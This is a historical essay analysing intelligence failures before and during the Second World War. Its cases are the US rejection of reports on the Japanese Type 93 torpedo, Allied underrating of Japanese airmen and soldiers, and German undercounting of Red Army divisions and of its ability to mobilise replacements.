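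Accounts conflict on how Smith-Hutton got his information about the Japanese torpedo. Samuel Cox, director of the US Navy's history office, describes a "walk-in", a source who volunteered the information, in *H-008-3* (2017). In the account given by The Tides of History, which follows the historian John Prados, Smith-Hutton met a Chinese-Japanese man at a tennis club and taught him to judge a torpedo's diameter by eye before the man visited a Japanese destroyer. The man estimated the diameter at up to 25 inches, whereas the Americans had assumed 21, and said a torpedoman had boasted that the weapon used only oxygen.

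Accounts of Washington's response also differ. Cox says the Office of Naval Intelligence passed the report to the Bureau of Ordnance as coming from an "impeccable source". The historian Aldrich, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Solomons Campaign Unleashing the Assassins Mace* (2009), agrees and says the Bureau declared such a weapon impossible. In Prados's version, Smith-Hutton reported on 22 April 1940 and got no reply. These could be the same episode if the Bureau rejected the report and nobody told Smith-Hutton. But neither Cox nor *The Tides of History* reproduces the Bureau's answer, and Smith-Hutton (1976) recorded his memories in interviews more than thirty years later. The tennis club and the exact wording of the rejection are therefore less certain than the fact that a warning reached Washington.

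Thomas Mahnken's *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002) challenges the common view that prewar American military intelligence was simply inept. The torpedo report gives his argument some support, because the intelligence officers obtained the essential fact and, on Cox's account, vouched for it. They had little power to do more. Stobie's *More to the Story* (2007) describes an Office of Naval Intelligence that the navy had largely confined to collecting and distributing information, while the War Plans Division evaluated it. On a technical question like this one, the department that built American torpedoes gave the decisive opinion.

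According to Cox, the Bureau believed that Japan could not have built a better torpedo than America had, and that compressed oxygen was too dangerous to use. The danger was real. Japanese cruisers sometimes blew up when bombs or shells hit their torpedoes, and at Midway the *Mogami* probably survived because her crew had thrown theirs overboard. But a navy may decide to accept a danger that has persuaded another to stop.

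If the informant did report the diameter, the Bureau could have used that part of the report without believing the rest. Since the 1920s Japanese cruisers and destroyers had carried a 24-inch torpedo that ran on ordinary air. Milford calculates that its range was a third longer and its warhead almost 75 per cent heavier than those of the 21-inch design the Japanese had enlarged to make it. An analyst who thought an oxygen torpedo impossible should still have raised his estimate of Japanese torpedoes based on their size alone.

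### How long the disbelief lasted

Allied ships first met the Type 93 at the battle of the Java Sea on 27 February 1942. According to Cox, two Japanese cruisers that the Allies had not seen used it to sink the Dutch cruisers *De Ruyter* and *Java*. Milford writes that the Japanese fired forty-three Type 93s in the battle, of which ten exploded early and none hit. He may be describing an earlier, long-range phase of the fighting, since both Dutch ships sank.

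A hit from beyond the supposed range of any torpedo should have led a navy to question that range. But some American crews thought a submarine had hit them, and War History Online's *With the Type 93 Torpedo, the Allies Didn't Know What Hit Them* adds that others blamed mines. Each new hit could therefore fit the old belief, as could each new Japanese aircraft that observers traced to a foreign original.

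The navy learned the truth in stages. The Office of Naval Intelligence concluded in a report of 20 April 1943, based on prisoner interrogations, that Japanese cruisers and destroyers did carry 24-inch torpedoes. That was two days short of three years after Smith-Hutton's report, if Prados has the date right, and nearly fourteen months after the Java Sea. Cox attributes the discovery to the recovery of intact torpedoes after the Guadalcanal campaign, also in 1943. War History Online, the weakest of these sources, says the Allies did not identify the oxygen propulsion until February 1944, but a gap between measuring the torpedo and understanding its engine is plausible.

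Crews at sea learned about the torpedo even later. In July 1943, a Type 93 fired from 22,000 yards sank the American destroyer *Strong*. By December 1944, the two offices that had disagreed in 1940 were jointly issuing a reference work on Japanese weapons, the U.S. Navy's *A Statistical Summary of Japanese Naval Matériel* (1944), because the fleet kept asking for one.

By Milford's count, torpedoes from Japanese surface ships sank or helped to sink twelve Allied cruisers and ten destroyers during the war, and seventeen of the twenty-two sank in 1942. One rejected report does not account for all these losses. Mahnken (2011), in *Asymmetric Warfare at Sea*, notes that the US Navy lost all but one of the major engagements off Guadalcanal despite having radar. The Japanese had trained hard for night fighting, while American doctrine was for cruisers to avoid it unless conditions were favourable.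 American destroyers opened with their guns and saved their torpedoes for larger ships, so the Japanese launched first and aimed at the gun flashes.

Range alone did not make the Type 93 deadly. At 49 knots it took about thirteen minutes to cover 20,000 metres, which gave a target plenty of time to turn. The Tides of History cites Joseph Czarnecki's study of twenty-one battles, in which about one Japanese torpedo in fifteen hit, less than half the rate he thinks the Japanese expected. Czarnecki believes the weapon's speed mattered more than its range. Long-range shots were most dangerous to captains who held a steady course because they thought they were out of reach. Acting on a correct estimate would have required only a few changes of course.

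### Forty feet of water

Japan's aircraft torpedoes, including those dropped at Pearl Harbor, burned kerosene in ordinary air rather than pure oxygen, according to NavWeaps. They were hard to use in a shallow harbour because a torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges well below its running depth before its controls can level it, and it may bury itself in the bottom.

On 15 February 1941 Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, wrote to Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet, that aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water to drop torpedoes successfully, and preferably 150. Pearl Harbor was about 40 feet deep. Three months earlier, British aircraft had torpedoed three Italian battleships at anchor in Taranto. The Washington Free Beacon's *How We Achieved Naval Supremacy* says Japanese planners studied that attack carefully.

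Stark's office corrected the guidance in a letter of 13 June. American and British torpedoes had by then made initial dives of considerably less than 75 feet, so the navy could no longer assume that an anchored ship was safe if an aircraft had room to make its run. The office weakened this warning by adding that an attack was much more likely in water of 60 feet or more. According to the letter, most of the torpedoes at Taranto had entered 78 to 90 feet of water, though several might have entered only 66 to 72.

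The attack on Taranto had cast doubt on the 75-foot minimum before Stark stated it, but it had not shown that torpedoes would run in 40 feet of water. Kimmel later testified that he had relied on the department's advice when he discounted a torpedo attack inside the harbour. The navy put no nets around the battleships.

The Japanese fitted their torpedo with wooden tail fins that steadied it in the air and broke off in the water, which made its dive shallower. Pilots practised dropping it from very low altitude over Kagoshima Bay, on Kyushu. The last modified torpedoes reached the carriers in November 1941, and on 7 December forty aircraft used them.

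American experience was a poor guide to what was possible, because the US Navy had hardly explored the problem. Its aircraft torpedo, the Mark 13, was so expensive and scarce that pre-war practice drops were extremely rare. The few that took place showed it running too deep, on the surface, off course or not at all. The navy responded by telling pilots to fly lower and slower. Tests after Midway showed that this made matters worse, because the torpedo then struck the water at too flat an angle and broke. The navy later solved much of the problem, as the Japanese had solved theirs, with fairly simple attachments. Rings added to the torpedo's tail and body protected its fins, slowed it and improved the angle at which it entered the water. By 1944 aircraft could drop it from 800 feet at 260 knots.

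### "We cannot do it, so they cannot"

Mirror-imaging applied to a weapon is an argument with several steps:

1. Our navy has not made the weapon work.
2. It failed because the problem is nearly insoluble, not because it spent or tested too little.
3. The rival's engineers are no better than ours.
4. The rival has no stronger reason than we have to accept the cost and danger of trying.
5. The rival therefore does not have the weapon.

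The US Navy had failed to produce an oxygen torpedo. In 1940 there was already reason to doubt that this failure proved the problem insoluble, because the British had put enriched-air torpedoes into service. The low opinion of Japanese engineers drew on a belief that the Japanese copied others, which Pyke also found in reports on aircraft. After the war, Captain Allan Dunning of the US Navy rated a Japanese torpedo above any British or American one and said German help did not account for such achievements, according to Time.

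American engineering would have been a poor guide to Japanese torpedoes even if the two countries' engineers were equally good, because Japan had much more reason to develop better ones. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 left Japan with fewer battleships than the United States, and it planned to reduce the American fleet with torpedoes before the main battle. One scheme called for cruisers to fire between 120 and 200 torpedoes from 20,000 metres. The Americans did not know about that scheme, but they knew the treaty ratios, and they had known from radio intelligence since 1927 that Japan meant to wait for their fleet in the western Pacific. They could have inferred that Japan would spend more on torpedoes than the United States did and tolerate more accidents.

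The Bureau of Ordnance had good reason to be sceptical. It had one report from one agent, and the same embassy would soon report Japanese aircraft that did not exist. The Bureau's own engineering experience was also evidence that an oxygen torpedo would be difficult to build. But it mistakenly treated "difficult" as "impossible", which left it no reason to look further. It could easily have asked for better measurements of Japanese torpedo tubes, which destroyers carry on deck.

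The Bureau also knew less about its own torpedoes than it thought. In 1938, half of the torpedoes that a destroyer command fired in practice off California malfunctioned, and many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling than to the mud. The instrument that recorded a torpedo's depth had the same error as the mechanism that controlled it, so tests did not reveal the problem. *Torpedoes* attributes the Bureau's slowness to accept the fleet's complaints during the war to "misplaced confidence in its own past work".

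A popular explanation of the 1940 rejection, given by the hobbyists' site WW2DB, is hubris and racial arrogance. Prejudice may have contributed, but professional pride is enough to explain both the rejection and the Bureau's disbelief in 1942 when American submarine captains reported that their own torpedoes ran too deep.

A country's own engineering is much better evidence of what a rival can do than of what it can't, because a working weapon proves that the thing is possible, while a failure may only reflect how hard its makers tried. In June 1941, Stark's office reasoned soundly from what British and American torpedoes had done. Japan had reasoned the same way in 1928, when it concluded from British torpedoes that oxygen was worth another attempt.

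### Secrecy as the alternative

Japanese secrecy, the rival explanation, accounts for American ignorance of the Type 93 only until 1940. Japan had kept the torpedo from the Americans for five years after adopting it, so analysts had no report to accept or reject, and no method of reasoning would have helped them. Secrecy does not explain the next three years, when the Americans had the essential fact and did not use it.

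Secrecy is a better explanation in the case of the shallow-water torpedo. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article on Japan's preparations, the Japanese navy closed its training areas around Kyushu to foreigners, censored newspaper stories and turned away passing ships. American codebreakers had recovered only about 8 per cent of the 50,000 groups in the main Japanese naval code. Parker (2013), in *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, argues that they might have given warning if they had concentrated on naval messages instead of diplomatic ones. The naval messages that the Americans intercepted that autumn, but translated only in 1945, pointed to a large carrier force preparing for a distant objective, and knowing of that force would have mattered more than knowing about the torpedo's wooden fins.

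No one in Washington appears to have received a report of those fins and dismissed it. Mirror-imaging explains February's 75-foot minimum, and perhaps why the Americans remained confident after it was withdrawn. Secrecy explains why they did not know that Japan had solved the problem. But they did not need to know that to protect the battleships, because they had already been told in the June letter not to rely on shallow water.

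## Japanese airmen and soldiers: stereotype or missing evidence?

The modified torpedoes used at Pearl Harbor needed well-practised crews. The Americans could have measured a captured torpedo, but they could have judged the crews' skill only from training, exercises and combat. Japan controlled who watched its training and exercises, and its combat in China showed only how its men performed against a weaker opponent.

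### Open classrooms and closed exercises

The Japanese navy let American officers visit its gunnery schools but never let them attend its exercises at sea. In many of their reports, as Pyke describes them, the Americans praised the teaching but complained that Japanese officers had too little experience at sea. One report of 1922 supported the complaint with a detailed calculation and called the navy "greatly over-rated". But because the Americans saw lessons and no manoeuvres, a navy that did both would have looked to them like one that mostly studied. The Japanese trained seven days a week, and losing ships and sailors in exercises was not unusual. The naval attaché in Tokyo reported these accidents and correctly concluded that the crews must have been simulating battle.

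Even when the Americans did watch drills, they could interpret similar behavior in opposite ways. In February 1928 the attaché saw a crew on the cruiser *Isuzu* work a 5.5-inch gun. The men clicked their heels between actions, which delayed them by several seconds, and he thought this rigidity would cause trouble if they suffered casualties. He had not seen a crew cope with casualties, but a later attaché did in 1937, when he watched a nearly identical drill on the old destroyer *Kuri*. Some of the men played dead, and the others took over their jobs perfectly. He wrote that they worked "like automatons", apparently as praise.

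Skill also varies within a force, so two honest observers could disagree because they had met different pilots. By late 1941 the Japanese navy had about 3,500 pilots, of whom Pyke counts only 900 as outstanding. Its slow and rigorous courses produced few graduates, but he considers them much better trained individually than British or American pilots. The navy's high standards made its pilots hard to replace, as American officers had foreseen. After its losses in China and against the Soviet Union in 1939, the army planned to train 1,700 pilots a year, but its schools were producing only 750 a year when the Pacific war began.

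### Foreign aviators and a recurring reservation

Foreign observers in the 1920s had a low opinion of Japanese airmen and could usually say why. Colonel Faure, who had led the French mission that trained Japanese army pilots in 1919, pointed to the number of aircraft they lost in training accidents. The pilots of Japan's first aircraft carrier practised their landings on a wooden platform ashore. An American summary of June 1927 described the flying as timid and attributed this to too much time in the classroom and too little in the air. A month later another report rated Japanese pilots "good" on a scale where Americans were "very good".

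By the middle of the next decade, several foreigners who had worked with Japanese airmen or watched them fly thought better of them. Pyke found their opinions in American files:

| Observer | What he had seen | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| German air force pilot, 1935 | Flying at army and navy air stations | Good |
| British air force pilot, 1935 | Flying at army and navy air stations | Good, but conservative in manoeuvre |
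| Parker and Burgoine of Bristol, 1935 | Japanese aviation, during working visits | Excellent, but lacking initiative and originality |
| Lucas of Hawker, 1935 | Ten weeks in Japan, mostly at a naval air station | Competent, and not to be underrated |
| Moffett of Wright Aeronautical, 1935 | Naval airmen and mechanics he was teaching about engines | Very poor at handling modern engines |
| Bertrandias of Douglas, 1937 | Commercial pilots | Weak at handling engines and large aircraft |

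The two harsh opinions concern engine handling, and Pyke thinks they were probably right because they agree. The favourable ones cover flying in general, but two of the rows also contain a reservation about boldness or initiative, and Parker and Burgoine never gave an example. Pyke suggests that they may have been uncomfortable simply saying that the Japanese flew well.

American officers questioned some of the insults they passed on. Moffett also called the navy's enlisted men stupid. When the naval attaché forwarded this report, he warned that Moffett's interpreter had struggled with technical language and that the resulting friction might have coloured Moffett's views. Pyke doubts this explanation, since Moffett had worked more closely with Japanese mechanics than the other visitors had, but takes the warning as a sign that the attaché was thinking critically.

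### What the Chinese had seen

After 1937, American reports on Japanese airmen became less frequent and much vaguer. One described the poor results of a bombing, gunnery and torpedo practice without any figures. Richard Kellett, a British officer who had taught at a Japanese army air school, reported that the school lacked instructors who could teach practical flying. In June 1939 the American assistant naval attaché for air watched fighters take off at night and called their formation "perfect" but "very open". Pyke takes "very open" as a hint that the pilots could not fly closer together. If so, the attaché had missed a deliberate improvement. After fighting in China, the Japanese had loosened their three-aircraft formation so that each pilot could manoeuvre freely.

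Chinese pilots had much better evidence, because they had fought the Japanese. In a report of 17 September 1940 they called Japanese dive-bombing "very poor" but said that bombing from level flight had improved tremendously. They rated the discipline of the navy's medium bombers as excellent and praised its carrier air groups particularly highly. They added that the Japanese now sent fighters with their bombers whenever possible. The Japanese navy had learned to do this through heavy losses. In four years of air combat over China it lost 1,169 aircraft and 828 men, mostly early in the war, when its bombers flew without escorts.

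American readers could easily discount this report, because poorly trained pilots might be too easily impressed. The Chinese air force rated its pilots ready for combat after basic training, and Americans had seen some of them stall and crash their trainers. But the Chinese had also criticised the dive-bombing, and even an unskilled pilot could notice that enemy bombers had an escort.

The American handbook on Japan's air services came out ten days later. It rated Japanese pilots poorly and blamed a "national tendency" towards slow thinking and routine, which supposedly kept Japan from training pilots as good as those of the leading European powers. It also rated maintenance poorly, though it credited the war in China with making both air services more formidable. The Chinese report is in the naval attaché's records and the handbook is in the army's intelligence files, so the officers who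 compiled the handbook may never have seen the report.

### Popular books and secret files

Popular writers went further. In *Sea Power and Today's War* (1939), Fletcher Pratt called the Japanese "daring but incompetent aviators". He claimed that as a race they had defective inner ears, which spoiled their balance, and that they were generally short-sighted and lacked the individuality that air combat required. Twelve years earlier, an official summary had faulted Japanese pilots for the opposite of daring, saying they were too timid.

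Pratt attributed the supposed weakness of Japanese airmen to race, and Pyke writes that no classified source did the same. The files Pyke quotes support him on claims about ears and eyes, but the contrast with Pratt is less clear for claims about character. A 1927 naval intelligence summary, prepared for congressional hearings, attributed Japanese officers' supposed inability to decide quickly or take responsibility to "racial characteristics". In 1936 the naval attaché watched the Japanese fleet's grand review and thought it well handled and formidable, but added that any late change of plan would have been too upsetting for "the methodical but unimaginative Japanese mind". Naval reviews follow a script, so he could not have learned from this one how the crews would react to a surprise.

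Official and popular writers therefore shared the belief that the Japanese lacked initiative, but the official files also contained much more favourable judgements. Less than three months before Pearl Harbor, Brigadier General Sherman Miles (1941), the acting head of US Army intelligence, gave the army's war planners his *Combat Estimate, Japan*. He called the Japanese army well trained and efficient, and Japan's naval personnel equal to those of Britain and America. He thought enlisted soldiers "somewhat lacking in initiative" but aggressive to the point of recklessness. He wrote that Japan's success in China could not show how its army compared with a Western one, and that only combat with a modern army could settle the question.

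He was more cautious in his estimate of the air services. He said four years of operations had made them considerably more efficient, but noted that they had faced no formidable opposition. He also attributed some of their proficiency to newly acquired German aircraft and advisers. Even so, he had told the planners to expect a dangerous enemy.

### British views before Malaya and Singapore

British officers made similar judgements about the Japanese, and some were harsher. *British intelligence and the Japanese challenge in Asia, 1914-1941* (Best, 2002) blames British underestimation on both racial assumptions and a shortage of intelligence resources. Preble's (2003) review of the book, *The Roots of Intelligence Failure*, quotes several of the reports. In 1919 Brigadier-General Woodroffe watched the Japanese army's manoeuvres and doubted, on the basis of "national psychology", that the Japanese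 would ever make first-class military pilots. One year's manoeuvres were no evidence for that prediction, though he could reasonably have said that the Japanese were not yet first-class, since Japan had barely begun to build its air services.

In December 1937 a British officer who had observed the Japanese army outside Shanghai concluded that it was not first-class and that Britain need not worry about fighting it. According to Best, the most common racial belief in such reports was that the Japanese adapted slowly to new situations. British analysts also described Japan's leaders as cautious, and one still did so in October 1941.

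Air Chief Marshal Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, the British commander-in-chief in the Far East, saw Japanese troops across the frontier from Hong Kong and dismissed the idea that they could form an "intelligent fighting force". The historian Christopher Thorne quotes the remark as an example of British contempt. From that distance, Brooke-Popham could judge little about the soldiers except their appearance. Another historian, Alvin Coox, lists the slovenly appearance of Japanese troops among the reasons Westerners underrated them.

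British estimates of the Japanese navy had also fallen. In May 1920 the British naval attaché in Tokyo had ranked it second only to the Royal Navy. According to the naval historian Arthur Marder, the Royal Navy later considered it only about as efficient as the Italian fleet. Miles's 1941 estimate was much closer to the attaché's 1920 opinion.

Some British estimates were better. John Ferris, who studied them in detail, found that many assessments of the Japanese army were strikingly accurate, but that the British systematically underrated the branches that relied on advanced technology. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises a later essay by Ferris as showing that Britain increasingly failed to notice Japan's progress in air power during the 1930s. General contempt for the Japanese should have distorted British officers' estimates of the infantry as well. The officers may instead have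 held a narrower stereotype, that Japanese soldiers were brave and hardy but bad with machines.

Some warnings did reach British commanders. Best found occasional estimates that stressed the Japanese threat or predicted Japanese success. The Far East Combined Bureau, the services' joint intelligence office, did not press its case clearly, and in his words it was addressing "an audience that was already profoundly deaf". The Japanese landing at Kota Bharu in Malaya in December 1941 took British officials completely by surprise.

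The fall of Singapore in February 1942 proved that British commanders had been overconfident, but it is a poor measure of how much they had underrated the average Japanese soldier. Kotani, in *Japanese Intelligence in WWII*, explains that Japanese historians usually attribute the early victories to repeated training for those operations and to the weakness of colonial garrisons made up mainly of local troops. A well-rehearsed army that attacks a weak garrison by surprise may win easily even if its individual soldiers are no better than the enemy thought.

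### Racism, secrecy or neglect

Historians once blamed these errors mainly on racism. David Kahn argued that intelligence had little to do with American views of Japan before December 1941, because racism and a misplaced faith in Japanese rationality distorted observers' judgement. John Dower described Western assessments as prejudice presented as fact. Coox also blamed racism, but he gave equal prominence to Japanese secrecy and the shortage of Western attachés, so his view is closer to later accounts than it first appears.

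The later historians disagree about how much racism mattered. Ferris treats it as one influence among many, while Best calls racial attitudes "the one overriding fatal flaw". Preble thinks that Best's own evidence points more strongly to scarce resources and bureaucratic rivalry, and that the Japanese deserve credit for hiding their strength. Ford describes prewar British views as contemptuous, but adds that Japanese secrecy and the lack of earlier fighting against Japan made matters worse.

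Pyke makes the strongest case that secrecy explains the errors. American reports on Japanese aviation became less accurate as Japan restricted access. If racism had been decisive, he argues, the reports of 1922 would have been as flawed as those of 1938.

This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because Japanese airmen had also improved. Suppose an officer combines what he observes with what he already believes:

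estimate = *w* × observed skill + (1 − *w*) × prior belief

Here *w* is the weight he gives to observation, which falls as he sees less. Suppose he believes Japanese pilots deserve 40 points out of 100, and that what he sees is accurate. The table gives his estimate, with the error in brackets.

| | Pilots' true skill is 45 | Pilots' true skill is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Good access (*w* = 0.8) | 44 (1 too low) | 72 (8 too low) |
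| Poor access (*w* = 0.2) | 41 (4 too low) | 48 (32 too low) |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the two explanations are hard to separate. In the 1920s Japanese pilots were inexperienced, so even a prejudiced officer would have been nearly right about them. By 1940 they were good, but he could seldom observe them. The large error in the bottom right-hand corner requires both a low prior belief and a lack of evidence. If his prior belief had been 80, the same secrecy would have caused no error.

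The best test is therefore what observers wrote when they had good access to skilled men, and the foreign aviators of 1935 came closest to having it. Most of them rated Japanese pilots as good or excellent, which supports Pyke. But Parker and Burgoine added that the pilots lacked initiative, without saying what they had seen. Pyke concedes that the same belief influenced many reports on Japanese sailors, even when American officers could observe them directly. Good access seems to have corrected observers' general ratings more easily than their stereotype about initiative.

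Historians could also check whether officers demanded more proof for praise of the Japanese than for criticism, as we would expect if prejudice was decisive. The marks readers left on American naval reports do not clearly show this. Readers underlined claims that the Japanese lacked initiative and learned slowly, but also a passage on how thoroughly the Japanese navy trained all its gunners and several reports of accidents during hard exercises. The replies attachés received would be better evidence, particularly replies to favourable and unfavourable reports based on equally good observation.

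A lack of information does not by itself make an estimate too low, which weakens secrecy as an explanation for the low ratings of Japanese airmen. When British intelligence lost much of its access to the Luftwaffe after 1936, it began to overrate German strength. To show that secrecy alone explains the low ratings, a historian would need to find that the same officers underrated other air forces that were equally closed to them.

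Wartime reports give some evidence of what happened when information improved. Ford (2005), in *British intelligence on Japanese army morale during the Pacific war*, found that the British based their estimates of Japanese morale on careful analysis, not preconceptions. They recognised that morale had been exceptional early in the war and concluded by late 1944 that it could deteriorate after repeated setbacks. British officers could therefore judge Japanese soldiers fairly, but by then they had lost Singapore, and a defeat on that scale might have changed even a prejudiced officer's mind. Some old beliefs survived even that defeat, since the Allies at first took a new Japanese army fighter for a copy of a German aircraft, and then of an Italian one.

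Neglect may explain part of what Pyke attributes to secrecy. Lieutenant Colonel Paul Thompson, an army engineer, contributed to a wartime American handbook on the Japanese army. According to its introduction, Americans should have learned much of its contents before December 1941 but had not seen the need. Britain had too few officers who could read Japanese, though it could have trained more even if Japan closed its airfields. It often used the intelligence resources it had to watch Soviet agents and anti-British feeling in India.

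Prejudice could have caused the neglect, since a government that expects little of a rival's army has little reason to pay for studying it. Records of why Britain underfunded its language programme might help to settle this. Prejudice need not have played a part if officials simply had no money, but if they refused funding because they thought Japan was not a serious enemy, the stereotype partly caused the lack of evidence.

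## German estimates of the Red Army and its power to replace losses

The German army, like the Western attachés in Tokyo, had to judge a closed country, and many of its officers despised that country's people. Unlike the attachés, it could listen to military radio traffic from just across the border. Before Operation Barbarossa, the invasion of 22 June 1941, the general staff needed to know how many divisions the Soviet Union had and how many more it could raise once the fighting began. An army of 200 divisions that can raise another 150 in six weeks may lose most of its original force and still be nearly as large as before.

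### What the planners expected to meet

Lieutenant Colonel Eberhard Kinzel headed Foreign Armies East, the general staff's Red Army section. The US Department of the Army's *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955) gives the figures that German planners used. It is based on captured German records and on accounts that German generals wrote after the war. *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of a US Army history, gives the number of German divisions for June 1941.

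| Date | Soviet forces expected in the west | German divisions for the attack | Forecast length |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1940 | 50–75 "good" divisions | 80–100 | 5 months |
| August 1940 | 96 infantry and 23 cavalry divisions, 28 mechanised brigades | 147 | 9–17 weeks |
| October 1940 | about 170 divisions | 145 | not stated |
| December 1940 | not stated | 137 | 8–10 weeks |
| June 1941 | 118 infantry and 20 cavalry divisions, 40 motorised and armoured brigades | 148 | not stated |

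The July figure comes from Hitler's meeting with the army's commander, Walther von Brauchitsch, five days before Kinzel briefed Franz Halder, the chief of the general staff. It counted only divisions the Germans considered good. The August figures are from the first full campaign plan, by General Erich Marcks. He left out the forces he expected the Soviet Union to keep on other borders, mainly facing Japan.

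Between August and December the planners raised their estimate of the Soviet divisions they would face and slightly reduced the number of German divisions they planned to use, yet they expected to need less time. The two forecasts are not quite alike, because Marcks was timing an advance to a line from Rostov to Archangel, while the officers who conferred in December were timing the defeat of the Soviet Union. Even so, the planners must have based their confidence on a belief about how the Soviet divisions would fight and what would happen after they lost, rather than on how many there were.

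### The count near the frontier

According to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, most Soviet accounts put 170 divisions and two brigades in the western military districts on 22 June. The Germans estimated that there were 138 divisions and 40 brigades in the border regions, a total of 178 formations, which was only about 3 per cent too many.

The Germans came so close partly because two errors cancelled out. The Red Army was reorganising its armour, having created eight mechanised corps in late 1940 and begun to form another twenty in February and March 1941. Twenty of the twenty-eight were in the western districts. *Soviet Forces*, an online compilation of strengths on the day of the invasion, lists two of these corps in the Leningrad district with four tank divisions and two mechanised divisions between them, or three per corps. On that pattern, the western districts had about 60 armoured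 and motorised divisions and about 110 infantry and cavalry divisions.

| Western districts, June 1941 | German estimate | Soviet accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry and cavalry | 138 divisions | about 110 divisions (arithmetic) |
| Armoured and motorised | 40 brigades | about 60 divisions (arithmetic) |
| Total formations | 178 | 172 |

The Germans therefore expected too much infantry and cavalry and too little armour. Calling the armoured formations brigades was a smaller error than it appears, because many of the new divisions were far from complete. A mechanised corps at full strength was meant to have 1,031 tanks, so twenty-eight corps would have needed almost 29,000 tanks, more than the Soviet Union had.

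The Soviet accounts are unclear on whether the 170 divisions include the tank and motorised ones. If the figure excludes them, the real total was about 230, and the German count was more than a fifth too low. But a separate Soviet total for the whole army, discussed below, makes this unlikely.

Megargee's claim that the Germans overestimated these units by 30 to 50 per cent implies that they expected between 221 and 255 divisions. The June figures total only about 210 formations, even with the rest of European Russia included. Megargee may be relying on another German document or a different definition of a unit. Under either estimate, the Germans did not expect too few formations near the frontier.

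### The divisions beyond radio range

According to the Department of the Army, radio interception was the Germans' only reliable source of intelligence before the invasion. They had listening stations from Finland to Bulgaria, but too few men and too little equipment, and they heard little from beyond the Dnepr and Desna rivers. Agents in Finland and Turkey helped trace troop movements. The Luftwaffe also made high-altitude reconnaissance flights, but Soviet protests limited them.

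The quality of the estimate followed the range of the radios. Megargee, drawing on the historian David Glantz, gives the Red Army 401 divisions on 1 August 1941, after it had formed 144 new ones and lost 46. It must therefore have started the war with 401 − 144 + 46 = 303. Subtracting the 170 in the west leaves 133 elsewhere. The German estimate for the whole Red Army was 170 infantry divisions, about 33 cavalry divisions and 46 brigades. In this comparison each brigade counts as one division:

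| June 1941 | German estimate | Soviet records | Share the Germans found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western districts | 178 | 170 | all |
| Everywhere else | about 72 | 133 | just over half |
| Whole Red Army | about 250 | 303 | about four-fifths |

The Germans had missed some 60 existing divisions, nearly all of them beyond German listening range. Some were on their way west, because on 13 May the Soviet general staff had ordered 28 divisions and four army headquarters to move from the Urals, the Caucasus and the Far East to form a second line of armies along the Dnepr and Dvina. By early July the Soviets had 212 divisions in the west, 42 more than on the day of the invasion. Most of the extra divisions were probably existing ones that had arrived by train, since there had been little time to form new ones.

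This second line damaged the German plan more than the same number of extra divisions on the border would have, because the Germans meant to destroy the Red Army west of the two rivers and expected to find little behind it.

The German figures for manpower are harder to judge. Glantz (2001), in *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945*, puts the Red Army at 5.5 million men in June 1941, about 2.7 million of them in the theatre of war. The German figure of 2 million is far lower, but it was probably an estimate of peacetime strength. David Thomas, one of Megargee's sources for that figure, also describes a Foreign Armies East paper of January 1941 that allowed for a Red Army of 6.2 million, probably its strength after mobilisation, and for millions more whom the Soviet Union could call up. If these readings are right, the section knew that the Soviet Union had the men and presumably doubted that it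 could equip and lead them in time.

### Halder's 200 and 360

Halder wrote in his diary on 11 August that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions at the outset and had already counted 360. If the Germans smashed a dozen, he added, "the Russians simply put up another dozen". Megargee warns that Halder edited the diary heavily after the war, so the wording may be less spontaneous than it seems, but if Halder was protecting his reputation, he had little reason to invent this admission.

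Halder's two numbers measure different things. The 200 is an estimate of the Red Army's size at one moment. It is close to the June estimate for the whole Soviet Union, which had about 203 infantry and cavalry divisions, not counting its 46 brigades.

The 360 is most likely a running total of every division the Germans had identified since the invasion, including those they had destroyed. They had certainly counted that way on 8 July, when Brauchitsch and Halder told Hitler that they had so far identified 164 Soviet rifle divisions. Of these, they said, 89 were destroyed, 46 could still fight, 18 were in secondary theatres and 11 had disappeared from view. Such a total never falls, even when divisions are destroyed. If the 360 was such a total, Halder was not facing 360 divisions on 11 August and had not missed 160 of them in June.

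Soviet records show 303 original divisions and 144 new ones, so 447 had existed at some point by 1 August, 247 more than the 200 that Halder remembered. The new divisions account for 144 of that shortfall, or 58 per cent. The other 103 already existed on 22 June, though the Germans had counted some of them as brigades. If those brigades are counted as divisions in the German figure, the new divisions' share of the shortfall rises to 73 per cent.

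Foreign Armies East counted the formations near the frontier roughly correctly but undercounted the army as a whole. Its failure to foresee mobilisation was the larger error, but between a quarter and two-fifths of the shortfall consisted of divisions that already existed. Kinder accounts that treat mobilisation as its only error are therefore wrong. Thomas considers the section's poor performance before the invasion beyond dispute, and thinks it did nothing to correct the general staff's old picture of Russia as a colossus made of clay.

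### How the Soviet Union replaced its losses

The Red Army kept its peacetime divisions below full strength and relied on reservists to fill them. *The World Will Hold Its Breath* and Megargee between them allow the main steps to be put in order:

1. In peacetime the military districts trained troops, supervised cadres (the permanent staff around whom a larger unit can form) and maintained the machinery for mobilisation.
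2. In late May 1941 the government called up nearly 800,000 reservists, which brought the armed forces to about 5 million men. Officer schools graduated their students early to lead them.
3. When Germany attacked, the five districts on the western frontier became fronts, the Soviet term for army groups, and took over the fighting.
4. By 1 July the Soviet Union had called up another 5.3 million men. The army had planned to take about 250,000 motor vehicles and 40,000 tractors from civilian use to make its units mobile.
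5. By 1 August it had formed 144 new divisions and 17 new field armies to command troops at the front.

In those 40 days the Red Army formed an average of 3.6 divisions a day and lost 1.2, so the Germans would have had to destroy divisions more than three times as fast to reduce its number of divisions.

In early July the Germans believed they had destroyed 89 rifle divisions in sixteen days, more than five a day. At that rate, without replacements, the other 75 would have lasted about two weeks. Halder's diary entry of 3 July, in which he judged the campaign won within a fortnight, makes sense if the Red Army was losing divisions that fast and could not replace them. But Soviet records show only 46 divisions lost by 1 August, perhaps because the Red Army kept many shattered divisions on its books and rebuilt them. German officers may have correctly judged that such divisions had stopped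 fighting but wrongly assumed they would not return.

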